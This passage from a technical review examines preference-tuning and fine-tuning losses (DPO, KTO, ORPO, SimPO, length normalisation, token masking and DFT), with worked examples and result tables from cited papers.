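The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. With the recommended $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5, an unmasked prompt would shift the comparison in this example by 1.1 to 1.3, about as much as the larger recommended margins. Training would also raise the probability of each prompt token, weighting it 40% as much as a token in the chosen response. If the chosen response were longer than the rejected one, training would instead make the same prompt less likely. If the method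 averages log-ratios, $P$ becomes $\Delta_x$, which is zero at the start of training, but the prompt still receives gradient.

Masking the prompt solves this problem, but a similar one remains when the two responses share an opening. If the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 150, each token in the shared opening has a net weight of $1/50 - 1/150$, two thirds of the weight of any other token in the chosen response. Averaging therefore makes a shared opening more likely when the chosen response is shorter and less likely when it is longer, regardless of the opening's content.

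When log-probabilities are averaged over length, the token count in the divisor needs the same mask as the sum. Hugging Face's length-normalised option divides by the number of unmasked tokens. If code masked a 10,000-token prompt in the sum but counted it in the divisor, the divisors for the chosen and rejected responses would be almost equal, and each "average" would be roughly the sum multiplied by the same small constant.

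### Methods that score each response separately

KTO trains on single responses that someone has labelled good or bad, so no second response is available to cancel the prompt. Meng and colleagues print its loss with a sign error in the second term, which would make bad responses likelier. With that sign corrected and a constant left out, the losses on a good and a bad response are

$$-\lambda_c\,\sigma(\beta\Delta_c - z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_r\,\sigma(\beta\Delta_r - z)$$

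where $z$ is $\beta$ times the average divergence between the model and its reference, and $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_r$ set the weight of each label. The formula conditions on the prompt, which implies a mask. Without one, good responses would make their prompts likelier and bad ones would make them less likely.

A large prompt term could also keep the model from learning much about the response. If training raises a prompt's log-probability from −200 to −150 and $\beta = 0.1$, the input to the sigmoid increases by 5. Unless $z$ rises to match, a response that started at the sigmoid's midpoint would receive less than 3% of its original gradient.

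Having paired data doesn't guarantee cancellation. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to reproducing published methods, gives the pairwise loss for a method called NCA as

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta_r)$$

Here each log-ratio enters the loss separately. A developer can check whether prompt masking matters for any pairwise loss by adding the same constant to both summed scores. If the loss changes, leaving the prompt unmasked would also change it, because the shared prompt adds the same amount to both scores.

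### Adding an SFT loss to DPO

DPO needs only to widen the gap between two responses. Lambert notes that training often makes both less likely, the rejected one by more. A common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

When Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO, it added a negative log-likelihood term on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2. This term has no counterpart for the rejected response that would cancel the prompt's contribution, so the prompt stays in the loss unless it is masked. With a 100-token prompt and a 50-token response, two thirds of the tokens in the unmasked term would come from the prompt. Prompt masking therefore matters as much for this term as it does in ordinary SFT, though it makes no difference to the DPO term.

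Published weights vary widely. Hugging Face gives one recipe for reasoning tasks with a weight of 1 and another, meant to prevent over-optimisation, with a weight of 0.005. These weights are hard to compare without knowing whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens. For a 200-token response, a weight of 0.005 on the summed loss equals a weight of 1 on the mean.

ORPO relies more heavily on its SFT loss. It uses no reference model and can start from a base model, combining SFT and preference tuning in one stage. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the geometric mean probabilities of the tokens in each response, its loss is

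$$-\log p_c - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} - \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}\right)$$

Hugging Face's recipe sets $\lambda$ to 0.1. At that value, if both mean probabilities are 0.4, the first term raises the chosen response's probability about twelve times as strongly as the second, so a mask on the first term affects most of the training signal.

ORPO's formula conditions on the prompt in both terms, but an implementation can include prompt tokens in the loss for one term and not the other. Code that copies the whole input into the labels and masks only padding would apply loss to the whole sequence in the first term, even if the second term covered only responses. Comparing ORPO with DPO would then also compare training with and without loss on prompts. If the second term did include the prompt, the prompt wouldn't cancel, since $p_c$ and $p_r$ are averages. Printing the labels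 for each term would show which tokens a particular version includes.

### Pairs with different histories

The cancellation requires both sequences to begin with the same text, and some methods of collecting pairs can break this requirement. *Tulu 3* built one of its datasets by rewriting prompts to relax one constraint, generating responses to the rewritten prompts, and using those responses as the rejected ones for the original prompts. The pairs are suitable for DPO because both responses come after the original prompt. If the software left the rewritten prompt in front of the rejected response, an unmasked loss would make that prompt less likely. Masking would prevent this, but the loss would still compare rewards for two different prompts, so the $Z(x)$ terms would no longer cancel.

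Tool outputs cause a more common version of the problem. Hugging Face allows tool calls and their results inside the chosen and rejected responses, but its manual describes no mask for the results. Suppose two agents each write 100 tokens and receive different 900-token web pages. A summed loss puts 90% of the token weight on the pages, which neither agent wrote, and training makes the rejected agent's page less likely even if it was accurate. *Search-R1* got better results by masking such passages in reinforcement learning, where failed attempts lower the passages' probability in the same way. That experiment didn't test DPO, but the similar gradient is a good reason to mask tool outputs in DPO too.

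Later user messages need the same treatment. If two conversations diverge at the assistant's first reply, the log-probabilities of the user's second message don't cancel, because the message may differ between the conversations and, even if it is identical, it follows a different history in each.

### How a sum treats long and short responses

DPO's summed loss gives every token after the responses diverge the same weight, so a 150-token rejected response gets three times the total weight of a 50-token chosen one. If every token becomes 2% more likely than under the reference model, the log-ratio is about 1 for a 50-token response and 10 for a 500-token one. The loss can therefore fall quickly if the model raises the probability of long chosen responses or lowers that of long rejected ones.

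Sources disagree about the direction of the resulting length bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* holds that summing penalises verbosity, because longer sequences have lower log-probabilities. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes the opposite bias, in which DPO's reward tends to rise with length. The first argument applies to raw log-probabilities, which are negative from the start. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so the reward for every response starts at zero, whatever its length.

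Meng and colleagues found that summing token log-probabilities in SimPO, instead of averaging them, causes a severe length bias. Without averaging, their model based on Mistral-7B wrote long, repetitive text. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers, was 11.9%, compared with 21.5% with averaging and 15.1% for DPO.

SimPO probably fails without averaging because summed log-probabilities depend so heavily on length. At an average log-probability of −2 per token, responses of 50 and 150 tokens have sums of −100 and −300. If the chosen response is the shorter one, it starts 20 units ahead even with $\beta = 0.1$, so the pair has almost no loss and contributes almost no gradient. If it is the longer one, it starts 20 units behind and the pair gets the full gradient. The model therefore learns almost entirely from pairs in which the longer response was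 preferred. DPO doesn't have this starting bias, so the result is good evidence for averaging only in SimPO. Meng and colleagues also tried averaging in DPO and found no consistent benefit.

### A penalty on length

DPO can still make answers much longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen responses were only slightly longer on average than the rejected ones (79.6 against 75.7 tokens for dialogue, 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries). After training, the answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

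Their remedy subtracts $\alpha$ times the response length from the reward. Carrying this through the DPO derivation gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r) + \alpha(n_c - n_r)\big)$$

The plus sign penalizes length because it raises the margin when the chosen response is longer, so the model learns less from that pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the initial gradient weight is 0.27 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter, compared with 0.5 without the penalty.

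With $\beta$ held fixed, the penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing how often GPT-4 preferred them to the dataset's chosen responses. Park and colleagues also compared penalised models with ordinary DPO models trained with a larger $\beta$, which kept them closer to the reference model and made their answers similar in length to the penalised models' answers. The penalised models had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. Because the answers were similar in length, GPT-4's preference for long answers can't explain that advantage.

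Park and colleagues attribute the lengthening to extrapolation beyond the training data. The log-ratio had little or no correlation with length for responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance for the models' own answers. Summing over tokens should produce some of this correlation anyway. When a model writes its own text, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so longer answers tend to have higher totals even if the model has learned no preference for length. The doubling of answer lengths is stronger evidence of the problem.

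### Averaging the log-ratios

Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, keep DPO's reference model and divide each log-ratio by the length of its response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\frac{\Delta_c}{n_c} - \frac{\Delta_r}{n_r}\right)\right)$$

Each response now gets the same total weight. In the pair with 50 and 150 tokens, a token in the short response counts three times as much as one in the long response, just as it would under the example mean in SFT.

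They tested this on Reddit summaries with Llama 2 7B, using a reward model both to label the pairs and to score the results. During the first one and a half epochs, averaging gave higher rewards for summaries of the same length. But by two epochs, the averaged models wrote longer summaries than the others, some ending in endless punctuation. All the models showed some of this behaviour, but it was worse with averaging. The favourable comparison leaves out that later period, so it supports averaging only for runs that stop before then.

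Averaging also changes the scale of $\beta$. Grinsztajn and colleagues write that averaging needed ten times the original value, but the best settings in their appendix are 0.1 without averaging and 3 with it. A factor of about 30 makes sense because averaging divides by the number of tokens, and the summaries in this dataset have roughly 35. A developer who switches from a sum to an average without changing $\beta$ therefore changes both the length normalization and the effective value of $\beta$.

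The *Tulu 3* team did much to popularise length-normalised DPO. It tested several methods on an early model that scored 55.7 before preference tuning:

| Method | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 52.9 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 46.8 |
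| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 57.3 |

The team concluded that only the length-normalised version improved on the starting model, but it tried six settings of that version and one of plain DPO. At the same learning rate and number of epochs, the normalised runs scored between 46.8 and 55.7, and plain DPO scored 55.2. The best run used one epoch, which raised the score at $\beta = 5$ by 3.9 points. Plain DPO might also have improved with one epoch, but the table has no such run.

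Later developers have often copied *Tulu 3*'s use of length-normalised DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, uses it with $\beta = 5$ for seven of its eight models. It also calls DPO "inherently length-normalized", but the original loss is not. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, uses the same $\beta$ and explains that a summed reward gap partly reflects length rather than quality.

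### The case against averaging

DPO's derivation starts from the reward of a whole response, and averaging changes the model that the loss is aiming for. Rearranging Grinsztajn and colleagues' result gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = n\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - k(x)\right)$$

where $n$ is the response length and $k(x)$ depends only on the prompt. In plain DPO, the factor $n$ is missing, so two equally good responses become likelier by the same factor. With averaging, they have the same log-ratio *per token*. If that is 0.02, a 50-token response becomes 2.7 times likelier and a 200-token response 55 times likelier. For responses with rewards below the threshold $\beta k(x)$, the longer of two equally bad ones loses more probability.

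Averaging therefore removes length from the comparison between rewards but brings it into the target model. Averaged training doesn't always lengthen answers, because real runs stop well before reaching that target and each token in a long response gets less weight during training. This may help explain why the averaged models in the summary experiment produced shorter outputs at first and longer ones by the end. Averaging also holds the model less firmly to its reference on long responses, because the effective penalty in the formula is $\beta/n$.

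In a more recent test, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the version of DPO from *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, which gives response tokens different weights but normally keeps each response's total weight proportional to its length. They removed that proportionality and raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2, which roughly compensates for the change when responses are about 360 tokens long.

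| Test | Total weight proportional to length | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.1% | 44.6% |

Huang and colleagues suspect that averaging hurts because it rewards quality per token rather than the response's total quality. Shorter answers could also explain part of the pattern. The only score that rose corrects for length, and Meng and colleagues warn that Arena-Hard may favour long answers because it has no such correction. Comparing answer lengths would help separate the two explanations.

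### Do newer comparisons favour one method?

Huang and colleagues also compared existing methods on two Llama 3 8B models, mostly with settings that Meng and colleagues had tuned.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT only | DPO | 22.9 | 6.54 | 38.5 |
| After SFT only | DPO with length penalty | 20.9 | 6.33 | 28.7 |
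| After SFT only | SimPO | 32.3 | 6.13 | 47.0 |
| Meta's Instruct model | DPO | 49.0 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| Meta's Instruct model | DPO with length penalty | 52.1 | 6.79 | 55.0 |
| Meta's Instruct model | SimPO | 56.8 | 6.51 | 54.9 |

SimPO leads clearly on AlpacaEval and comes last of the three on MT-Bench, though MT-Bench has only 80 questions and separates methods poorly. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found DPO ahead of SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, by 36.1 to 28.4, after training the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same pairs. Over eleven benchmarks, DPO averaged 63.4 and SimPO 62.4. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length averaging, because SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a margin.

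*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports answer lengths alongside scores, which makes the trade-off easier to see:

| Method | Mean of five benchmarks | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.8 | 372 |
| DPO with an SFT loss | 52.7 | 308 |
| DPO with length penalty | 52.6 | 250 |
| SimPO | 50.5 | 336 |

The penalty shortened answers by a third with almost no loss in performance on these benchmarks, and the added SFT loss shortened them by 17%. The paper calls the penalty "length-normed DPO", although it doesn't divide by length, so a method's name isn't enough to identify its loss.

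Another option is to reduce the weight of the extra tokens in the longer response. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) multiplies the log-probability of the tokens beyond the shorter response's length by a factor between 0 and 1. It reports answers 10% to 40% shorter. A factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO. A factor of 0 masks the extra tokens, including the longer response's end marker, so that response no longer affects when the model stops.

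### Is the bias in the data or in the loss?

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference methods, notes that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity if the chosen responses are systematically longer, and presents SimPO's length averaging as the direct remedy. But averaging changes only how much each token counts, so the model can still learn to write longer responses if annotators usually prefer them.

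Like the reward-model loss, the summed loss doesn't favour length without such a skew. If a short and a long response to the same prompt each win half of their comparisons, the gradients from those comparisons cancel when both log-ratios are zero, with either a sum or an average. A sum can amplify an existing skew, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that it does.

In one of the datasets used by Meng and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, the chosen responses are slightly shorter than the rejected ones, averaging 357 tokens against 366. After DPO on this data, the Llama 3 Instruct model's average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 1,899 to 1,837. SimPO reduced it to a similar 1,825. The drop under DPO is hard to reconcile with the idea that summing always lengthens answers, although the model started with long answers and had already been through Meta's own training.

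Correcting the data's length bias can go too far, as it can with reward models. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests this on MultiPref, a dataset of real human comparisons. The length penalty removed 77% to 89% of the increase in length that DPO caused, but the resulting models preferred the shorter of two responses, reversing the bias. SamPO, which samples tokens from the longer response so that both contribute the same number, produced longer answers than DPO.

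*BA-DPO* instead learns from the data how much of the preference for length to treat as bias. Its estimate was about 0.7 for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.99 if every win by a longer response counts as bias. It is hard to tell whether the smaller correction gives better answers, because the judge scored the 8-billion-parameter models in order of answer length.

A cleaner test would balance the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in one dataset, train on the balanced and original versions with both a summed and a length-averaged loss, and tune $\beta$ separately for each loss. The length skew would be the cause if answers grew longer only with the original data, and the loss would be the cause if they grew longer under one loss on both versions. None of these comparisons was set up this way, so a developer who sees answers getting longer should first check the response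 lengths in the preference data.

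## Should every token of a response count equally?

Length averaging changes how much a whole response counts, but every token within it still counts equally. A few words may decide whether a long answer is right, while much of the rest is commas, articles and phrases that any competent answer would contain. Researchers have tried masking or down-weighting some response tokens. In SFT, this brings large gains on maths, but the same methods fail when the model has something new to learn. In preference tuning, the gains are smaller and hard to separate from other changes to the loss.

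### End markers and role headers in DPO

When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, it masked the role headers and end markers in both responses of each DPO pair because its models had been repeating the ends of their answers or stopping abruptly. Meta suggested that the loss caused these faults by pushing the probability of tokens common to both responses up and down at the same time. The developers of TeleChat2 (2025), a Chinese model family, adopted the mask for end tokens.

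The header at the start of a reply cancels just as the prompt does, so masking it changes nothing, and this explanation can't be right for it. A header can matter only after the responses diverge, for example when each contains several messages separated by tool calls.

DPO makes stopping more likely after the chosen response and less likely after the rejected one. A model could in principle learn both, because the two end markers follow different text. But the network uses the same output vector for the end marker everywhere, and its internal state at the end of one finished answer probably resembles its state at the end of another. Suppose the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.95 after the chosen response and 0.6 after the rejected one. DPO raises the marker's logit in the first case and lowers it in the second, in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.05 for the chosen response and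 0.40 for the rejected one. The downward change is larger, so training changes whatever the two positions share in a way that makes stopping less likely. If the probabilities were swapped, it would make stopping more likely. This would explain both of Meta's symptoms, but Meta gave no figures that could test it.

Even with the end marker masked, the loss also still affects how likely the model is to stop. When DPO raises the probability of a word in the chosen response, it lowers the probability of the end marker at that position, and when it lowers the probability of a word in the rejected response, it raises the end marker's probability there.

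*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the repetition in a Chinese dialogue model for therapy with autistic children. After DPO, the model gave the end marker a much lower probability at the end of a reference answer than it had after SFT. Its own answers grew from an average of 9.5 tokens to 17.8, and the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%.

### Masking the most frequent tokens

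Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, mask a few dozen vocabulary items wherever they occur in a response. They count tokens in the first 4,000 training pairs and mask every item that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. For Llama 3 this gives 50 items, mostly words such as "the" and "of", punctuation, line breaks and formatting symbols. If $w(v)$ is 0 for those items and 1 for all others, and $\delta_t$ is the log-ratio of a single token, the loss is

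$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{chosen}} w(y_t)\,\delta_t \;-\; \beta\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{rejected}} w(y_t)\,\delta_t\Big)$$

One argument against counting every token equally is that frequent tokens take up much of the loss but carry little information about which response is better. In HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons, 69 items account for 55% of all response tokens and 86% of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair.

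To check how much preference information the frequent tokens hold, the researchers edited responses and had an existing reward model rank them. With full responses, its ranking agreed with the human label 67.8% of the time. With only the frequent tokens left, agreement was 51.7%, close to guessing. That isn't surprising, since a reward model can hardly judge a string of articles and commas, whereas DPO scores each "the" given all the preceding text. It is fairer to compare two ways of deleting the same number of tokens. Agreement was 61.4% after removing the frequent ones and 56.7% after removing random ones, so the frequent tokens do seem to matter less.

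The mask also improved the trained models. Each pair of figures gives plain DPO first and the frequency mask second.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.72 → 52.78 | 8.43 → 8.53 | 52.1 → 53.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.43 → 53.06 | 7.66 → 7.89 | 34.9 → 36.5 |

The AlpacaEval gains are several times the reported margins of error, but I doubt the explanation because the gains depend so narrowly on the threshold. On Llama 3, masking about 25 items gave 48.15% and masking about 100 gave 42.70%, both worse than plain DPO. If frequent tokens only added noise, masking the 25 most frequent should have given part of the benefit.

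The control for the choice of tokens is also weak. Masking 50 items drawn at random from a vocabulary of over 100,000 scored 50.18%, about the same as plain DPO, but such items hardly ever occur in a response. By the researchers' count for Qwen2.5, a random mask would need about 21,000 items to cover as many positions as the frequent ones, which make up 38% of response tokens. They used masks of that size to compare token statistics, but not to train a model. So the gain might come from dropping a third of the terms, regardless of which ones. That would shrink the sum inside the sigmoid, somewhat as a smaller $\beta$ does, and the $\beta$ used for both methods, 0.01, was the smallest of the three values tried.

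The published lists of frequent tokens include the end marker, so some of the method's effect may come from masking that marker, as Meta does. Responses in the Qwen2.5 count average 397 tokens, so the end marker makes up about 0.25% of the total. That is above the 0.2% threshold but below the 0.41% threshold that masks 25 items, so the run with 25 may have left the marker in the loss. Masking it can't explain all the results, though, because the run with 100 items must have masked it too and did worst of all.

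### Masking what the two responses share

Lai and colleagues decide token by token within each pair. They wanted their therapy model to stop agreeing with a child's mistakes or following the child off topic. For 912 such situations, they had GPT-4.1 minimally edit the model's reply, turning a bad reply into a good one or the reverse. The replies average only 13 to 16 characters.

Their method, TD-DPO, changes token weights only in the rejected reply. Tokens that differ from the chosen reply get a weight of 2, and shared tokens get 0.5. The table compares this with other weightings on 182 test cases, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model. All the methods in the table except plain DPO give differing tokens a weight of 2 in each reply they reweight.

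| Loss | Weight of shared tokens (chosen, rejected) | Replies not sycophantic | Tokens per reply | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1, 1 | 86.8% | 17.8 | 4.1% |
| Shared tokens masked | 0, 0 | 87.9% | 9.3 | 0.5% |
| Both responses reweighted | 0.5, 0.5 | 90.1% | 11.0 | 1.4% |
| Chosen response reweighted | 0.5, 1 | 80.8% | 17.2 | 5.3% |
| TD-DPO | 1, 0.5 | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.3% |

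Masking the shared tokens did worse than TD-DPO by eight cases out of 182, and made replies slightly longer and more repetitive. But compared with plain DPO, it did slightly better on sycophancy, halved the length of replies and removed most of the repetition. Some of TD-DPO's lead may come from tuning, since the researchers appear to have picked the weights of 2 and 0.5 using the same benchmark.

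They conclude that shared tokens act as anchors that keep the model stable, so their weight should be low but not zero. The table suggests a more specific reason, which is that a shared opening no longer cancels out of the DPO loss when its weights are unequal. In TD-DPO, the opening counts fully in the chosen reply and half in the rejected one, so training makes it more likely, much as an added SFT loss on the chosen reply would. Reweighting only the chosen reply makes the shared text less likely, and that version has the worst score and the most repetition. If the end marker counts as shared, the same imbalance encourages stopping in TD-DPO and discourages it in the reversed version.

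The two masking experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to, since both masks did at least as well as plain DPO. On some pairs, the two masks give the same loss. In the earlier Paris and Lyon pair, for example, both remove the full stop and the end marker, leaving only the city names.

The masks differ when a frequent token distinguishes the two responses. The frequency mask's list for Qwen2.5 contains the digits 0 to 5, and the model's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. If a correct solution ends in 12 and a wrong one in 15, the frequency mask hides the digits that differ, while the shared-token mask keeps them. Chat benchmarks would show little of this problem, so I would check the list before using a frequency mask on preference data about maths.

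### Learning which tokens matter

Other methods use a model to select or weight tokens. SePO first trains a model with DPO, uses it to estimate a reward for every token, and then trains the final model only on selected tokens. SparsePO learns a weight for each token during training, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Saini and colleagues kept the top 30% of tokens for SePO and found that the two methods beat plain DPO on AlpacaEval by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Their paper proposes a competing method, so these figures may understate the gains from both.

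Choosing tokens by the model's uncertainty worked badly on the therapy data. ConfPO trains on the tokens the model gives low probability, and only 70.3% of its replies avoided sycophancy, compared with 86.8% for plain DPO. Lai and colleagues found that the low-probability tokens matched the edited ones hardly better than a random selection of the same size did (an overlap score of 0.63 against 0.59). A model can give high probability to tokens that agree with a child's mistake, and ConfPO does not train on those tokens.

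### Weighting SFT tokens by their probability

In SFT there is no second response to compare with, so the weights have to come from somewhere else. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, use the model's own probability for each token. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the reference token and $\text{sg}$ means that the gradient treats the weight as a constant.

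The motivation comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a response only as often as it writes that response. SFT trains on the reference response every time, however unlikely the model was to write it. This is like reinforcement learning with a reward of $1/p$ for matching the reference, where $p$ is the model's probability of writing it, so the reward becomes enormous for unlikely text. Multiplying by $p$ cancels this factor. The researchers apply the weight to single tokens because the probability of a whole response is so close to zero that using it would leave almost no training signal.

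Ordinary cross-entropy pushes up the reference token's logit by $1-p$, and DFT by $p(1-p)$. The table also includes a cruder method that drops every token with probability below 0.2.

| Probability of the reference token | Cross-entropy | DFT | Tokens below 0.2 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

DFT hardly changes the gradient from a token the model already expects, but it cuts the gradient from a very surprising one by a factor of 100. After training with DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation marks and words like "the" and "let", for which a writer often has several equally good options.

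DFT improves greatly on ordinary SFT in maths, and other teams have reproduced the result. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested the objective $-p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, used DFT as a baseline for their own method. The table gives average accuracy over five maths benchmarks, with ordinary SFT first and DFT or its equivalent second.

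| Base model | Wu and colleagues | Li, Qiu and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.33 → 11.02 | 6.49 → 10.56 | 4.34 → 7.21 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 9.82 → 18.15 | 11.10 → 19.11 | 8.75 → 15.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 18.01 → 31.58 | 17.00 → 32.75 | 15.47 → 29.30 |

All three teams trained on problems from the same collection, NuminaMath, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of data. Wu and colleagues also report gains on code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B initially scored 62.2% on HumanEval, a programming test. After training on general chat data, it scored 54.9% with ordinary SFT and 67.7% with DFT.

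### Better maths or fewer stray tokens?

Suppose that after some text, the training data continues with one token 60% of the time and another 40%. Ordinary SFT teaches the model those frequencies. DFT gives the more common token a larger weight once the model rates it as more likely, which raises its probability further. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that all the probability ends up on the most common token. Real training stops well before that point, but the model's probabilities still become more concentrated.

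This affects how to interpret the maths scores, because Wu and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of 1, where each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Over a solution of several hundred tokens, a model with diffuse predictions will occasionally produce a poor token and go wrong. A sharper model does this less often, even if it has learned no more maths. A user could get some of the same benefit from an ordinary SFT model by lowering the temperature.

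Several results suggest this. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on correct solutions it had written itself, ordinary SFT scored 23.97 and DFT scored 35.43. These solutions contain no wording foreign to the model, so protection from unnatural reference text can't explain much of the gap. Li, Qiu and colleagues got their largest gains by training on only the 10% of tokens that the base model already predicted best, which can teach it little new maths.

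Li, He and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. They froze a model after ordinary SFT, then trained small controls that scale the effect of the fine-tuning up or down, solely to make the model's predictions more certain. On Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B this scored 37.84, five points above DFT, although the second stage didn't train the model to predict any reference token. The controls can also suppress or reverse parts of what SFT taught, so they do more than sharpen predictions. Testing ordinary SFT and DFT at several temperatures would show how much of the difference remains.

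### When the surprising tokens are the lesson

A token can be surprising because the wording is arbitrary or because it contains information the model hasn't learned. DFT shrinks the loss in both cases. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people asked a search engine, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy was 31.24% before training, 36.62% after ordinary SFT, and 30.14% after DFT.

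Li, Qiu and colleagues relate this to how well the base model predicts the training data. On maths solutions, the average token probability was 0.76 to 0.81, and the DFT-like loss clearly outperformed ordinary SFT. On medical reasoning it was about 0.5, and the two losses were nearly tied. On puzzles in which letters are drawn with text characters, it was about 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of those puzzles after ordinary SFT and none after training with the DFT-like loss. At a probability of 0.01, the DFT-like loss produces about a hundredth of the usual gradient, so training barely begins.

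The same pattern appeared in general instruction tuning. As the base model grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters, the preferred loss on AlpacaEval changed from ordinary cross-entropy to the DFT-like loss. A developer can measure the average token probability in a few minutes before choosing a loss, which I think is the most useful result in this literature.

Dropping low-probability tokens from the loss works about as well as DFT when the model is already strong in the subject. With a cut-off of 0.2, the maths average for Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B was 32.04, compared with 32.75 for the DFT-like loss and 17.00 for ordinary SFT. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) justify a similar mask by arguing that low-probability tokens are mostly replaceable expressions.

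*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) proposes such a mask for a different purpose, to keep fine-tuning from damaging a model's other abilities. Selective Token Masking removes the loss on tokens to which the model assigns too low a probability. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) tested a version that masks a fixed share of tokens. They trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to translate Amharic into English, which it could barely do before. COMET measures translation quality, and the last column averages eight general benchmarks.

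| Training | COMET, Amharic to English | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 44.9 |
| Ordinary SFT | 71.5 | 38.6 |
| Most surprising 15% of tokens masked | 65.9 | 39.1 |

The mask reduced the gain in translation by more than a fifth and reduced the 6.3-point loss elsewhere by only half a point. It seems to have done relatively better on Arabic and Spanish, where the model had less to learn.

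Probability alone can't distinguish noise from new information, but the model's certainty might help. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reduces the weight of "confident conflicts", tokens where the model strongly expects something different from the reference. Tokens the model is unsure about keep most of their weight. In the Amharic test, this method learned as much as ordinary SFT (71.6 on translation) but forgot nearly as much (38.9 on the general benchmarks). Masking the confident conflicts completely gave slightly better results on the general benchmarks (39.9) and slightly worse results on translation (71.0).

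Jia and colleagues also reduce the weight of very easy tokens. Their weight depends on the gap $g_t$ between the reference token's logit and that of its strongest rival:

$$w_t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(g_t-1.5)^2}{2\times 0.8^2}\right)$$

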